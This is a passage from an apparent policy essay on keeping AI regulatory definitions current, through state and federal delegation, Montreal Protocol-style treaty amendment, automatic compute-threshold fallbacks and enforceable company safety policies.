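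California's Department of Technology can review definitions and recommend new ones, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade legislators. Even if it did so immediately, an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendation was due. Legislators could act faster only by passing an urgency law, which needs a two-thirds vote.

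They could shorten this by letting the department adopt the new definition as a regulation that takes effect after six months unless the legislature passes a law against it. Congress could give a federal agency the same kind of power, but it could not copy the EU's procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision by itself. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop a bad update, so it should state the limits of the agency's power clearly when it grants that power.

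The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on capabilities and a process for updating it. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but it would bring back the measurement problems METR encountered at Anthropic. Courts would also review whether the agency had stayed within its powers, and a company could sue to delay an update for a year or more.

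Treaty parties can also agree in advance on a power to amend. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can bind everyone. The original protocol required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996.

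The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, but adding a new one requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same rule could lower its cap on computing power by majority vote. But if the danger moved from large training runs to some other technique, the parties would need an amendment, which any of them could refuse. States that care most about their freedom to develop AI might also refuse to join a treaty that others could tighten without their consent.

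### Fallbacks that take effect automatically

A power to amend is useless if its holder doesn't use it. A savings clause avoids this problem by naming the replacement in advance, and an AI clause could do the same. For example, California could halve its compute threshold every 16 months unless the legislature adopted a new definition. A threshold of 10^26 in January 2026 would then fall to 5 × 10^25 in May 2027 and 2.5 × 10^25 in September 2028.

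Those numbers could still be wrong, even though no judge would have to choose them. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, models as capable as those that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need only about 5 × 10^24 by September 2028, and the fallback would still not cover many of them. If progress stalled, the fallback would cover harmless models every year, just as the Clean Air Act's 250-ton threshold would have covered schools and grocery stores. California's revenue threshold would exempt small companies from most of the duties, so this mistake would do less harm.

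An automatic numerical threshold is safer when combined with another trigger. The EU lets the Commission designate a powerful model that falls below its threshold, and in *Utility Air* the plants that needed permits for other reasons accounted for most of the emissions. If a dangerous model escapes the rules only when both triggers fail, drafters don't need to predict perfectly how either will work.

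A company's policy could provide that any change weakening a safeguard expires after a year unless an outside panel approves it, and that the stricter earlier text then returns. The earlier text would replace a failed promise somewhat as a default owner takes the property when a gift fails. But a company that can amend its policy can also delete this fallback.

The company could make deleting the fallback expensive by placing money with an independent trustee, who would give it to safety research if the company did so. A court could enforce that arrangement because it would involve a real fund and a trustee with duties. But the sum would have to be large compared with the profit from releasing a model early, and paying it would not repair any harm the model did. A legislature could achieve more by requiring companies to keep the stricter text in force until the panel approves a change.

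The fallback also affects how people behave before the deadline. A's children could do nothing about the date of A's death, whereas a developer can often slow an evaluation by withholding data. The fallback should therefore be something the developer wants to avoid, but not so severe that nobody will let it happen. If a missed deadline would shut down a model that millions of people use, legislators will probably postpone the deadline, as the EU did with its high-risk duties. They are more likely to accept a requirement that the developer's next model pass an outside test before release.
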